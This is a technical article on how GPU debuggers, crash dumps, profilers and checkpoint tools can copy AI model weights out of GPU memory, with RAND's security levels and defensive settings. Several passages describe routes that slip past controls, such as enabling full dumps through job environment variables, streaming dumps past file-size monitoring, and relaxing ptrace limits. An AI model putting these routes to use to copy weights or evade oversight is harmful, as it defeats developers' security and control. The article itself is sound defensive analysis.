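# Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps that can copy model weights out of GPU memory

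## Where model weights sit while a GPU uses them

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. To run the model, a server loads the weights into the memory of one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do a neural network's arithmetic. The weights normally stay there, unencrypted, for as long as the model runs. Engineers maintain these servers with debuggers, which stop a program and show what is in its memory; profilers, which measure where a program spends its time; and core dumps, which are files that record a program's memory and state, usually at the moment it crashed. Some of these tools can read GPU memory, and some can write it to a file, so anyone who obtains that file may have the model.

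*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US policy research organisation RAND (2024), is the best-known public study of weight theft and draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the study's lead author says that a developer's monitoring of its online service no longer helps once somebody else runs the model, and that further training can remove the model's built-in refusals. The thief still needs chips, compatible software and the model's architecture, but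 RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

### Device memory, host memory and the driver

A GPU server has memory for its ordinary processor (the CPU) and separate memory for the GPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the chipmaker's guide to its CUDA software, calls these host memory and device memory. Programs run fastest when data sits in the memory of the processor that uses it, according to NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory*, so weights belong in device memory. The server typically reads the weights from a file in storage into host memory, then copies them to the GPU.

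The server has to decrypt the weights before the GPU can use them, because encrypted weights look like random bytes and multiplying them would produce nonsense. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. Even in RAND's more demanding designs, code inside the protected hardware decrypts the weights before running the model. Disk encryption therefore protects the weights if someone steals the drive, but not from a tool that reads memory after decryption. While the weights are in ordinary host memory, the operating system may also swap them out to disk. NVIDIA's page-locked host memory, which programs need anyway for some kinds of fast transfer, prevents this.

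Programs control the GPU through its driver, the software that allocates device memory, moves data in and out, and starts GPU kernels (small programs that run on the GPU). Each allocation belongs to a context, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* likens to an ordinary process on the CPU. A context has its own address space, and the system cleans up its resources when the context ends. The same address in two contexts points to different memory, so a second program on the server cannot just reuse the first one's addresses. The CPU also cannot directly read an allocation made for the GPU alone, even on machines where the two chips share a fast coherent link. The exception is "managed" memory, which code on either processor can use and whose contents may move between the two. A tool that captures only host (CPU) memory will therefore miss weights in GPU-only allocations, though it may capture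 a staging copy or managed memory that is on the host at the time.

These barriers sometimes fail. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious process extract another program's private GPU memory. Debugging tools seldom need such a flaw, because the process that owns the weights, and any library loaded into it, can use the driver to copy them back to host memory at any time. A debugger with rights over the process can do much the same.

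### A model of one terabyte

A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 125 gigabytes (GB) on each of eight GPUs if the server splits the weights evenly. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models already took up 1 TB or more.

Each GPU needs more than 125 GB of memory because the weights share it with other data. This includes activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, which are created and discarded as the model runs. A language model also caches results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. This cache is built from users' conversations, so a full copy of GPU memory from a production server is a privacy problem as well as a theft problem.

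Training adds gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, and optimizer state, which the training method keeps from one step to the next. Adam, a widely used method, stores two running averages per weight. At four bytes each, these averages take up 8 TB for the trillion-parameter model, which is one reason training uses many more than eight GPUs. Many training set-ups also keep a second, higher-precision copy of the weights, so a memory dump from a training cluster can contain the weights twice.

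A thief might not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models compressed to four bits per weight still perform decently, which halves the example to 500 GB. Many models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their sub-networks for any given token, and RAND considers it possible that a quarter of such a model's weights would provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. In the example, that means 100 GB or less, and a single GPU holds 125 GB of the weights. The comparison is a little unfair, since a slice cut across every layer would not run by itself, but it is still a poor idea to approve a dump just because it came from only one GPU.

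### Reading, copying and leaving the machine

When people say a tool "leaks" weights, they could mean any of three events. The tool may read memory, as when an engineer looks at a few suspicious values on a screen. It may write a copy to disk, such as a 125 GB crash dump. The copy may then leave the machine when a service uploads it, an engineer attaches it to a bug report, or an intruder sends it out.

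Each event can happen without the next, and each calls for a different defence. Process permissions limit who can read the weights. Rules about where dumps go, who can open them and how soon the server deletes them limit the damage from a copy. Network controls make it harder to send the weights out, and the size of the weights helps the defender here, because a terabyte of outgoing traffic is easier to notice than a password. But these controls come too late if the server writes its dumps straight to shared storage, because the copy is then created outside the machine.

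For any given tool, then, a defender needs to know:

- What does it read? The contents of memory, or only timings, error codes and hardware counts?
- Where does the copy go? To a screen, a local disk, shared storage or another company?
- Which permission does it need? Ownership of the process, administrator rights, or just a setting?

GPU core dumps depend partly on settings that a program can apply globally or to a single context, as NVIDIA's *Context Management* describes.

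### RAND's five security levels

How much this matters depends on which attackers the developer is trying to keep out. RAND's framework defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand. It lists measures for each level, which add to those of the levels below. RAND says the levels are meant to help calibrate plans, not to serve as a compliance standard. The table lists the measures most relevant to tools that can access memory.

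| Level | Attacker | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log for the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, encrypted in storage; monitoring of copies on the internal network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations; interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, which shields data in use; hardware limits on output |
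| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, even at the cost of availability |

SL5 puts security before availability, which restricts debugging. RAND's example is a ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network to debug a critical production fault. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

RAND's urgent recommendations for AI companies in 2024 included gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces to the weights. An interface here is any route by which a person or program interacts with the weights. At SL3, even authorised users should have no direct read access. RAND suggests that the security team could instead certify narrow functions, such as a service that takes in text and returns only tokens. It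 could also let researchers run any code they like in an environment that meters the output, or work freely in an isolated room from which no storage device leaves.

Debuggers fall under this heading. RAND says that "popular software for debugging and interpretability research" satisfies none of the alternatives, because it gives full access to the weights. Code that returns only one weight at a time also fails the test, because it can be run repeatedly until it has returned them all. SL3 requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve every intentional copy of the full weights, but a crash handler that dumps device memory makes its copy without any approval.

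For the metered option, RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive a quota of 1 GB of output a month. At that rate, extracting one GPU's 125 GB would take more than ten years, and the full terabyte 83 years. A full memory dump writes out the same data in one go. RAND's figures are illustrative and not quite consistent. It also suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the weights per year, which is 10 GB in this example, but a single researcher's quota comes to 12 GB a year. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them an excellent safeguard that hinders legitimate users little, and others called them ineffective and badly disruptive.

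The SL3 benchmark rules out a debugger that has both unrestricted access to the weights and an unrestricted way to send them out. An engineer could still use a debugger inside the isolated room, or in the metered environment as long as its output counts against the quota.

Weights suit this kind of control because they are a definite set of data. A 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, adapts the five levels to the know-how behind AI systems. That know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak in a short conversation.

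### Outsiders, insiders and accidents

An outside attacker must first gain access, perhaps through a software flaw or a stolen password. If a debugger is already installed on the server, the attacker doesn't need to bring one, and using it may look like routine maintenance. The tools also bring in outside code. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the software that developers use to train models and monitor training runs has "enormous sprawling dependencies", any of which an attacker might compromise.

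Insiders already have access. Nevo gives the example of a company that grants 50 employees full read access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The 98 percent is a guess and independence is a simplification, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows with the number of people who have access. That number includes every engineer who can attach a debugger to the model's process, even those not on the official access list. RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, but SL3 does. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders, since an intruder using an employee's account looks much like the employee.

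Weights can end up somewhere with weaker protection by accident. RAND's examples include leftover training files and "temporary" copies that a researcher made and forgot. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. Copies of other kinds of data have been exposed before. Attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure, non-production environment, and in 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that covered more than intended. A crash dump poses a similar risk because software creates it automatically, while everyone is busy restoring the service, and it may stay on the disk long after the fault is fixed.

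## GPU core dumps and the cuda-gdb debugger

vLLM is an open-source inference engine, the software that loads a language model onto GPUs and uses it to answer requests. Its developers kept running into illegal memory accesses, faults in which a GPU kernel tries to read or write an address that it has no right to use. Kaichao You, in *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), explained how the project traces these faults with GPU core dumps. On its default settings, the same feature can write a whole model to disk.

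### Tracing a fault to its GPU kernel

The CPU queues GPU kernels one after another and continues with other work without waiting for them to finish. A failure therefore shows up only at some later call to the driver, and the error message points to that call. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework vLLM is built on, prints a warning that its stack trace (the list of functions that were running) may be wrong. In Kaichao You's experience, these traces are "basically always incorrect and pretty worthless".

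PyTorch suggests a setting that makes the CPU wait for each GPU kernel to finish. This doesn't help if the program never checks whether its launches succeeded. With CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of kernels that the CPU launches together, the engineer learns only that the graph failed, not which kernel in it. In one of the post's test programs, a faulty kernel ran just before a healthy one, and the error surfaced only when the CPU later copied data back. A core dump identified both the faulty kernel and the thread that had failed.

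The real bug was in MRope, a GPU kernel that vLLM's developers had added for rotary embedding, which marks each token's position by rotating the vectors that represent it. MRope worked only for models that rotate the whole of each vector. GLM-4.5V, a new model at the time, rotates only part of each vector, so MRope accessed memory outside its bounds. The error message pointed to a file of code that combines results from several GPUs, which was "very misleading". The core dump showed that the fault was in MRope, and the developers fixed it.

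Some faulty GPU kernels run forever instead of crashing. A keyboard interrupt doesn't stop such a program, because Python acts on the interrupt only once it is running Python code again, and it is still waiting for the GPU. Killing the program works but destroys the evidence. Kaichao You's follow-up some months later, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, showed that an engineer can ask the driver for a core dump while the program hangs. In a test with a deliberate endless loop, the dump led to the exact line of code. vLLM's developers used the two techniques together on a hang in one of their attention backends, the code that computes how tokens influence each other. The mistake came from example code in CUTLASS, a library that vLLM had built on, and has since been corrected there.

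### From exception to file

NVIDIA documents the process in its manual for cuda-gdb, the company's GPU debugger, and in its driver reference. With dumps switched on, a fault leads to a file in roughly this way:

1. A GPU thread does something illegal. The hardware raises an exception and passes it to the driver. Without dumps, the driver would normally just mark the context as unusable and leave the program running.
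2. The driver stops the GPU and collects the state of each streaming multiprocessor, the units of the chip that run threads. This shows which GPU kernel was running and which instruction it had reached.
3. The driver works out how large the file must be and creates it.
4. It copies global memory into the file. This is the part of device memory that holds a program's large allocations, including the weights.
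5. It adds some tables that describe the GPU, then aborts the program on the CPU. By default this also triggers an ordinary host core dump.

The sample log in NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual shows the driver writing out 1 GiB of global memory. In a user's log from an eight-GPU machine, posted in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *CUDA coredump file corrupted*, the driver wrote 16.8 GB of global memory to the program's working directory. The program appears to freeze during the write unless progress messages are on.

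GPU core dumps are off by default. Once they are turned on, a dump includes by default "all memory regions that it is able to access", according to the *Coredump Attributes Control API* chapter of NVIDIA's driver reference. If an engineer turns on core dumps to find a bug and changes no other settings, the dump is therefore set to include a copy of the weights.

One crash can produce several core dumps. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs share a GPU, and if one of them triggers a dump, every other program on the same MPS server fails too. Each one that has dumps enabled then writes its own.

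### The flags that leave memory out

NVIDIA provides flags that shrink the dump. Four each leave out one kind of memory: global memory, local memory (private to one thread), shared memory (a small store on the chip for a group of threads) and constant memory. A fifth leaves out some copies of the program's code. NVIDIA calls these five flags the lightweight set, and Kaichao You recommends the same five because a full dump of a large model would take up hundreds of gigabytes.

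In the example of a one-terabyte model on eight GPUs, the flags change the result as follows.

| Setting | What the driver writes | Weights in the dump |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Every region it can access | 125 GB per GPU, 1 TB from all eight |
| `faulted_contexts_only` | Only contexts in which an exception occurred | The same, if the model's own context failed |
| `skip_global_memory` alone | Everything except global memory | Fragments that threads were working on |
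| Lightweight set | The error and the state of the threads | At most a few values in registers |
| `log_only` | A log entry, with no dump file | None |

Even if a separate process runs each of eight GPUs, a crash in one could plausibly lead to dumps of the entire model, not just the eighth on that GPU. Programs that spread a model over several GPUs often let each GPU address the others' memory directly. Kaichao You notes that when one process exits, the others lose access to its memory, and their next attempt to use it counts as an illegal memory access. The post mentions this as a source of false alarms during shutdown. But a process normally aborts after writing its dump, so one real fault could cause the same error on the remaining GPUs and trigger their dumps too. A drive that writes 5 GB a second would need 25 seconds for each 125 GB.

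NVIDIA's descriptions of `skip_global_memory` conflict. The debugger manual describes the flag as leaving out both global and constant memory, but CUDA 12.6 moved constant memory to a separate flag, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The driver reference instead describes `skip_global_memory` as leaving out global data "that does not belong to any context". Ordinary allocations do belong to a context, so taken literally, this would mean that the weights stay in the dump even when the flag is set.

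Kaichao You's test of the endless loop suggests otherwise. The program had data in device memory, but with the lightweight set enabled, the driver logged writing 0 bytes of global memory to the dump. Defenders can repeat this check in a few minutes on their own driver version with a harmless model, and the result is better evidence than either description.

The same check is worth doing when upgrading CUDA. Older versions had a separate environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts) for lightweight dumps. NVIDIA declared it obsolete in CUDA 12.5 and removed support for it from the debugger in 13.0. The release notes don't explain what happens if a job still sets the variable. If the driver ignores it, a job that used to produce small, harmless dumps will start producing full ones. The driver reference also warns that mixing the old settings with the new flags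 can have undefined results.

The `log_only` option is the safest for the weights because the driver writes no dump file. Instead, it logs the kind of exception, the instruction's address and the stack trace. NVIDIA added the option to the debugger's release notes in version 13.3, in May 2026.

### Where the copy goes

By default, the file is saved in the program's working directory. NVIDIA's two documents give different default names for it, one ending in `.nvcudmp` and the other beginning with `core.cuda`, so a search for stray dumps should cover both. Whoever configures the job can choose another name and location.

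That choice matters a lot on clusters, where most jobs run in containers. A container is an isolated environment that the cluster typically deletes when the job fails, and the dump would be deleted with it. Kaichao You therefore suggests sending dumps to persistent storage. This is sensible for a lightweight dump, but a full dump would leave the weights in storage after the container is deleted, where more people may be able to read them.

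Dumps can also be moved automatically. *GPU Core Dumps*, a page from the documentation of NVIDIA's Spark RAPIDS data-processing software, describes how the cluster manager YARN can collect dumps along with a job's logs and copy them to a distributed file system. It warns that low limits on file size may interfere with large dumps. A company could use such a limit to help protect its weights. A cap of 1 GB, which is RAND's suggested monthly quota for a researcher, would normally allow lightweight dumps and block full ones.

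NVIDIA's driver can also stream a dump straight into another program, for instance to compress it. The full file may then never exist on the local disk, so defenders who watch only for large new files would miss the dump. They also need to watch network traffic.

An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual states that engineers can inspect a dump on a computer without a GPU. A company can therefore keep dumps on an isolated analysis machine, but an attacker could also read one on an ordinary laptop with enough disk space. A full dump contains raw memory rather than an organized model file, so the attacker would still need the skill to work out which bytes belong to which layer.

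### Debugging a live program

cuda-gdb extends GDB, the GNU Project's debugger, so that engineers can debug the CPU and GPU parts of a program together. They can stop the program at a chosen line, run it step by step, and look at the memory of any GPU thread. NVIDIA lists what the debugger can display, and the list includes data in global memory and anything that the program allocated with CUDA's standard function for device memory. The weights fall under both. The debugger can also change values, so somebody with access to it could tamper with a model as well as read it.

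A live debugging session is hard to overlook on a busy server. When one GPU reaches a breakpoint, the debugger pauses every GPU running CUDA on that system, or at least every GPU assigned to the program, so users' requests would stall. This is a good reason not to debug a production inference node by hand, and it makes an unexplained stall worth investigating.

An engineer can use cuda-gdb from another machine by connecting over the network to its server component, which runs on the same machine as the program. Any data the engineer inspects then crosses the network, so the firewall becomes part of what protects the weights. If nobody has a legitimate reason to debug a production inference node remotely, the server component shouldn't be installed there.

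One setting, a compromise between a live session and a dump, lets a program run normally until an exception occurs, then makes it stop and wait for a debugger with the contents of device memory intact. Nothing has left memory at this point, which is an advantage over a full dump. But the server is unavailable until someone attends to it, and Kaichao You finds the method less convenient because it needs more manual work.

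Memory can also be copied without a crash, so defenders who look only for crashed programs will miss the following methods. The technique that vLLM's developers use on hanging programs also works on healthy ones. If someone enabled the feature when the program started, the driver opens a channel through which a user can request a dump at any time. An engineer in a cuda-gdb session can also save a core file and then let the program continue, an option that NVIDIA introduced in version 12.7. Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for checking memory errors, can produce a dump when it detects an error. NVIDIA's *Developer Tools & Techniques* describes a checkpointing feature that saves a running process's device memory so that the process can resume later.

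### What the permissions stop

Linux controls debuggers mainly through ptrace, the system call that lets one process inspect or alter another. Some Linux distributions by default prevent a debugger from attaching to a program that is already running. NVIDIA's manual gives two ways around this, which are to start the debugger as root, the administrator account, or to relax the ptrace restriction. Only root can relax the restriction, but the change then applies to every program on the machine, and the manual explains how to make it permanent. A server may therefore still have the relaxed setting after everyone has forgotten the debugging session it was meant for.

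The restriction applies to programs that are already running. Someone who controls how a program starts can instead launch it under cuda-gdb, either locally or remotely.

Containers also restrict debuggers. AMD tells users who run the equivalent debugger for its own GPUs in a container to give the container an extra capability, SYS_PTRACE, and to switch off seccomp, the filter that limits which system calls a container may make. Both settings are easy to spot in a job's configuration, so a cluster can reject any production job that uses them.

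NVIDIA disables debuggers and profilers by default on its virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one physical GPU. An operator has to enable the tools separately for each virtual machine, and doing so has the visible side effect of disabling that machine's migration to another host. However, large models usually occupy whole GPUs. In that arrangement, known as pass-through, the virtual machine's own driver controls the GPU and bypasses NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager, so the default probably doesn't protect those models.

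These barriers don't stop an administrator with root on the host, who can run the debugger, relax the ptrace restriction or give a container any capability it lacks. An administrator with root only inside a virtual machine that uses a virtual GPU has less control, because the setting that enables the tools is outside the virtual machine. Otherwise, ordinary Linux permissions don't protect the weights from root and were never meant to. Confidential computing mode is designed to do so, and it allows GPU core dumps only if DevTools mode is on.

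An employee who has no administrator rights and cannot attach a debugger may still be able to copy the weights if they can edit a production job's startup settings, a permission many engineers need. GPU core dumps are controlled by environment variables, and NVIDIA mentions no ptrace or root requirement for using them. The driver writes the dump on behalf of the program that already owns the memory. The job must also restart, something must trigger the dump, the program must be able to write the file, and the employee must be able to read it. In many clusters, none of these conditions is a serious obstacle.

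Configuring dumps in the program's own code, which the driver allows, would not solve this. NVIDIA gives priority to environment variables present before CUDA starts, so the employee's setting would permanently override the program's.

The same rule can help the defender. If the system that launches jobs sets these variables to turn dumps off and rejects any other value, no library can later turn them on through the driver's interface. Code can still change the variables before CUDA starts, as a short Python example does in *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. The launcher cannot prevent that, so a company also has to control what code runs next to the weights. A program can also register a function that the driver calls when a dump begins, before it collects any data. The driver waits for that function to finish, which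 leaves time to send an alert.

### AMD's debugger and core dumps

AMD's debugger, ROCgdb, is likewise an extension of GDB and debugs both CPU and GPU code. When a GPU fault occurs outside the debugger, AMD's runtime writes the state of the GPU and its threads to one file, and Linux writes the CPU-side memory to another. Engineers then merge the two files. ROCgdb can also write a core file on request. According to AMD, it pauses the program's threads while it writes the file and resumes them afterwards.

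Where NVIDIA uses environment variables to control dumps, AMD's runtime follows the general Linux limit on the size of core files, and a limit of zero prevents both files. An administrator can set a ceiling that ordinary users cannot raise, so an employee who can only edit a job's settings is less able to turn on dumps than with NVIDIA's variables. But an administrator who raises the limit to collect ordinary crash reports also permits GPU core dumps, perhaps without realising it. AMD's page lists no equivalent of NVIDIA's flags for leaving memory out, and it doesn't specify how much device memory the GPU file contains. A defender should assume that the file includes the weights until a test shows otherwise.

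AMD calls its GPU debugging support a prototype, and some of its limitations happen to help defenders. ROCgdb doesn't work with GDB's server for remote sessions or with SR-IOV, a common way of dividing a GPU between virtual machines. The runtime can't produce a GPU core dump while the debugger is attached, and it writes no GPU file if the fault is on the CPU side. AMD says it aims to remove these restrictions in future releases, so they are a poor basis for a security policy.

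### The case for lightweight dumps

NVIDIA warns that enabling core dumps can slow a program down even when no exception occurs. According to the driver reference, this happens because the GPU tries to keep groups of threads from finishing until any memory faults have surfaced. A flag prevents this delay, but a faulty thread may then finish before the driver catches it. Neither NVIDIA nor vLLM gives a figure for the slowdown, but Kaichao You advises against enabling core dumps in production and recommends turning them on only once developers can reproduce the error reliably.

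This advice is about speed, but it leads to the policy a security team would want. The advice works less well for faults that nobody can reproduce. In OPALX's *amd lumi debug*, a scientific software project's notes on debugging AMD GPUs at the LUMI supercomputer, a crash disappeared when the developers turned on debugging aids. They concluded that the bug probably depended on timing and warned against mistaking its disappearance for a fix. If such a fault appears only under real traffic, engineers have a fair argument for collecting some kind of dump on production machines.

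A core dump doesn't have to be full to help find a bug. vLLM's developers found the MRope bug from the name of the GPU kernel alone, and their recommended settings leave out all memory contents. In the test with the endless loop, a dump without global memory was enough to identify the line of code. Line information helped there. Developers add it when they compile the program, but vLLM's standard build omits it to save space. For complicated GPU kernels, Kaichao You works back from the failed instruction through the compiled code to the full chain of functions, which takes some effort but doesn't require the weights.

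Constant memory holds the arguments that the program passed to the GPU kernel, such as sizes and addresses. In a case like MRope's, the sizes could show an engineer why the fault happened as well as where. Including constant memory in the dump adds little risk, because it is far too small to hold a model, but it can make the dump less reliable. In the forum thread with the Python example, the user had left out global, shared and local memory but not constant memory, and after thousands of GPU threads failed at once, the dump sometimes didn't appear or crashed the debugger. Kaichao You finds that leaving out constant memory is sometimes necessary in this situation.

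Some faults produce no usable dump of either kind. Hardware errors, such as a failed access to another GPU's memory over NVLink, don't trigger a dump because the driver can't attribute them to a thread. Running out of memory doesn't trigger one either, nor do some kinds of illegal access on certain GPUs and driver versions.

A lightweight dump may not reveal the cause of a crash when that cause lies in the data. For example, if a GPU kernel looks up an address in a table and an earlier step has put a wrong number there, the dump shows where the program failed but not the wrong number. Even then, Kaichao You recommends isolating the kernel, reproducing the fault in a small example and examining it with Compute Sanitizer. Such an example can often use made-up numbers instead of the real weights.

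vLLM's posts describe successes that one project chose to publish, so they don't tell us how often a lightweight dump fails to settle the matter. For crashes and hangs, though, they make a good case that engineers should start with a log entry or a lightweight dump, and should have to explain what they expect to find in memory before anyone approves a full one.

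## Profilers: Nsight Compute, Nsight Systems and PyTorch

Engineers use profilers to find out why a working program runs too slowly. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for studying a single GPU kernel in detail, often begins by copying all the device memory that the kernel can reach, which can include model weights. A security team could easily overlook this because profilers are meant for measurement. Nsight Systems, which draws a timeline of what a server's CPU and GPUs are doing, generally does not copy the weights.

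### Why Nsight Compute copies memory

Nsight Compute inserts its own libraries into the program's process, where they intercept calls to the driver, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*. These libraries collect measurements when the program launches a GPU kernel. Many of the measurements come from performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as memory reads. The GPU can collect only a limited number of counters at once, so the tool runs the same GPU kernel several times and collects a different group on each pass. Other measurements require extra instructions inside the GPU kernel, which would distort the counters, so the tool collects these measurements in separate passes. The sample output in NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute CLI* shows 46 passes over a GPU kernel that only adds two lists of about a million numbers.

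Repeating a GPU kernel gives meaningful results only if it starts with the same data each time. The *CUPTI Checkpoint API Tutorial*, from the open-source project eunomia-bpf, gives the example of a kernel that adds up an array of 1,048,576 ones and stores its partial sums in the same array. The first run gives the right total, but the second gives a wrong one because it starts from the overwritten array.

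Nsight Compute's default solution is kernel replay:

1. Before the first pass, the tool saves all the GPU memory that the GPU kernel can access.
2. It runs the GPU kernel and works out which parts of that memory have changed.
3. Before each later pass, it restores only those parts.

During inference, GPU kernels read the weights without changing them. The tool therefore saves the weights in step 1 and never needs the copy.

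The tool skips the copy if a single pass is enough. The number of passes depends on the GPU and on which measurements the engineer selects. The default set doesn't guarantee a single pass, since it takes 46 in NVIDIA's example.

### Where the copy of a one-terabyte model goes

During kernel replay, Nsight Compute puts the copy in the fastest storage available. It copies data in device memory to spare device memory first, then to host memory once the spare runs out. NVIDIA doesn't describe any step in which kernel replay writes this copy to a file.

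Suppose the one-terabyte model runs on eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. The weights take up 125 GB per GPU and the cache and other data, say, 50 GB, which leaves 17 GB free. A GPU kernel usually works on only one layer, but it can address everything in its context. NVIDIA also mentions saving "context memory" in the tool's release notes, so a defender should assume that the tool saves all 175 GB. At most 17 GB of this fits on the GPU, so at least 158 GB goes to host memory.

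By default, Nsight Compute handles a program's processes in turn, so host memory probably holds only one GPU's copy at a time. This doesn't work for kernels that exchange data between GPUs, because each one waits for the others. Another setting runs and replays these kernels together. All eight copies could then exist at once, taking up about 1.26 TB of host memory if the server has that much.

The copy that Nsight Compute makes in host memory during kernel replay doesn't leave the machine by itself, but a tool that reads only host memory may find weights there that it would otherwise miss. The operating system could also swap part of the copy to disk, and if the program crashes during replay, an ordinary host core dump could include the copy.

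Nsight Compute has three other replay modes, two of which avoid the copy.

| Replay mode | What the tool repeats | Does it save memory? | With the one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel (default) | One GPU kernel | Yes, unless one pass is enough | Up to 175 GB per GPU |
| Range | A marked stretch of driver calls and GPU kernels | As necessary, from host and device memory | Depends on the stretch |
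| Application | The whole program | No | The server loads 1 TB for every pass |
| Application range | The whole program, to measure a marked stretch | No | The server loads 1 TB for every pass |

Application replay is safer for the weights but slow. With 46 passes, the server would read 46 TB from storage. The program must also do the same GPU work on every run, which a server answering live requests doesn't. Kernel replay is the only mode that can profile a CUDA graph as a single unit, which engineers might want to do with an inference engine that depends on these graphs.

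Profiling a model of the same shape with random weights is often a better option. A dense matrix multiplication takes the same number of operations whatever the numbers are, so the results should be close to those for the real model. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to imitate, because the real weights determine which experts receive the most work.

### What the report file keeps

Nsight Compute's lasting output is a report file, which it writes to a temporary location unless the engineer chooses to keep it. According to NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute*, the report contains the information collected for each GPU kernel launch, including measurements, launch settings and links to the source code. The description doesn't mention the memory that the tool saved for replay, so a report should be far smaller than the model. The file-size limit that blocks full core dumps would therefore let most reports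 through, and a 100 GB report would need an explanation.

The file can still contain trade secrets. Nsight Compute normally includes the compiled code of the GPU kernels, although NVIDIA added an option to leave it out in version 2025.3. Engineers can also import source files. Anyone with the software can open the file on another machine. If a company has written unusually fast GPU kernels, the file would give away some of the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect.

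Engineers often run Nsight Compute from their own workstations. It then logs in to the server over SSH, copies its command-line profiler there, runs the program and brings the report back. The profiler stays on the server for future sessions. So an engineer who can log in to a server and write to a directory there can install the profiler even if it isn't part of the server's standard software.

Unlike a debugger, Nsight Compute can attach to a running program only if somebody started that program with the tool's libraries. An intruder would therefore have to restart an ordinary inference server first, which people would probably notice. Version 2026.2.1 added a way for a program to load the libraries itself while it runs, so an intruder who controls the program's code can now attach too. Nsight Compute doesn't support profiling on GPUs in confidential computing mode.

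### CUPTI and its checkpoints

Many other profilers, including PyTorch's, rely on the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI), an NVIDIA library that gives tools access to traces and counters. NVIDIA lists CUDA calls, GPU kernels and memory copies among the events CUPTI can trace. A trace of a memory copy records facts such as its size and duration, but not the data copied.

CUPTI also has a checkpoint interface, which lets a program save the state of a context and restore it later. It serves the same purpose as kernel replay, but it can also save data to the file system. According to NVIDIA's *CUpti_Checkpoint*, a checkpoint uses device memory first, then host memory, then the file system. The program can tell CUPTI to keep some device and host memory free, but NVIDIA hasn't implemented the similar limit it intended for the file system. On a server with little spare memory, much of the 175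 GB could end up on disk even if nobody asked for a file.

A checkpoint can also last much longer than the copy in kernel replay, which the tool needs only until the final pass. eunomia-bpf suggests saving a checkpoint at the start of each training epoch (one run through the training data), so the program can return to it if training goes wrong. For a large model, this could keep a second copy of the weights around for days.

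Operators can check whether a program calls CUPTI's checkpoint functions and reject those calls in any job that holds real weights on a production inference node. This makes more sense than banning CUPTI altogether, which would stop engineers from collecting harmless timings. The check only catches honest programs, though, since malicious code inside the process can copy the weights without CUPTI.

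NVIDIA also has a separate utility with a similar name, cuda-checkpoint. According to NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU*, it suspends a program's GPU work, copies its device memory to the host and releases the GPU. CRIU, a Linux tool for saving processes, can then save the program to files, including this copy. These files are meant to last, and a defender should treat them like a full core dump.

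### Timelines from Nsight Systems and PyTorch

Nsight Systems records when the program called the driver, when each GPU kernel ran and how long each memory copy took. It draws a timeline from these records without replaying anything. It saves the results in a report file, which engineers can export to other formats, as NVIDIA's *User Guide* for the tool describes. Nsight Systems is usually the right tool to start with when a program is slow, because it shows which GPU kernels are worth a closer look.

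However, Nsight Compute can run a system-wide trace and open the Nsight Systems timeline, where an engineer can right-click a GPU kernel to set up a detailed profile. A company that approves timelines but not copies of memory needs to enforce that difference itself, and an approval for "Nsight" or "profiling" is too vague to distinguish between them.

PyTorch has three features that engineers may call traces or snapshots:

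- **The profiler** records the name and duration of each operation. On request, it adds the shapes of the tensors (the arrays that hold weights and other data), the amount of memory used and the lines of code responsible.
- **A memory snapshot** helps to find out why a program has run out of memory. It lists the blocks of device memory that PyTorch has reserved, with their addresses and sizes, and can include the code that requested them.
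- **An execution trace** records the sequence of operations and their inputs, so that engineers can reproduce the workload elsewhere. It identifies tensors by number, shape and data type. Single numbers, such as a scaling factor, may appear as actual values.

In ordinary use, none of the three profilers stores weight values. Despite its name, a PyTorch memory snapshot records how memory is divided up but not its contents.

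Execution traces deserve the most caution. Reproducing some operations requires realistic integers, such as the row numbers in a table lookup, because random ones could point outside the table. A version of PyTorch or an in-house extension might therefore save integer tensors, which could include the model's weights if they are stored as 8-bit integers.

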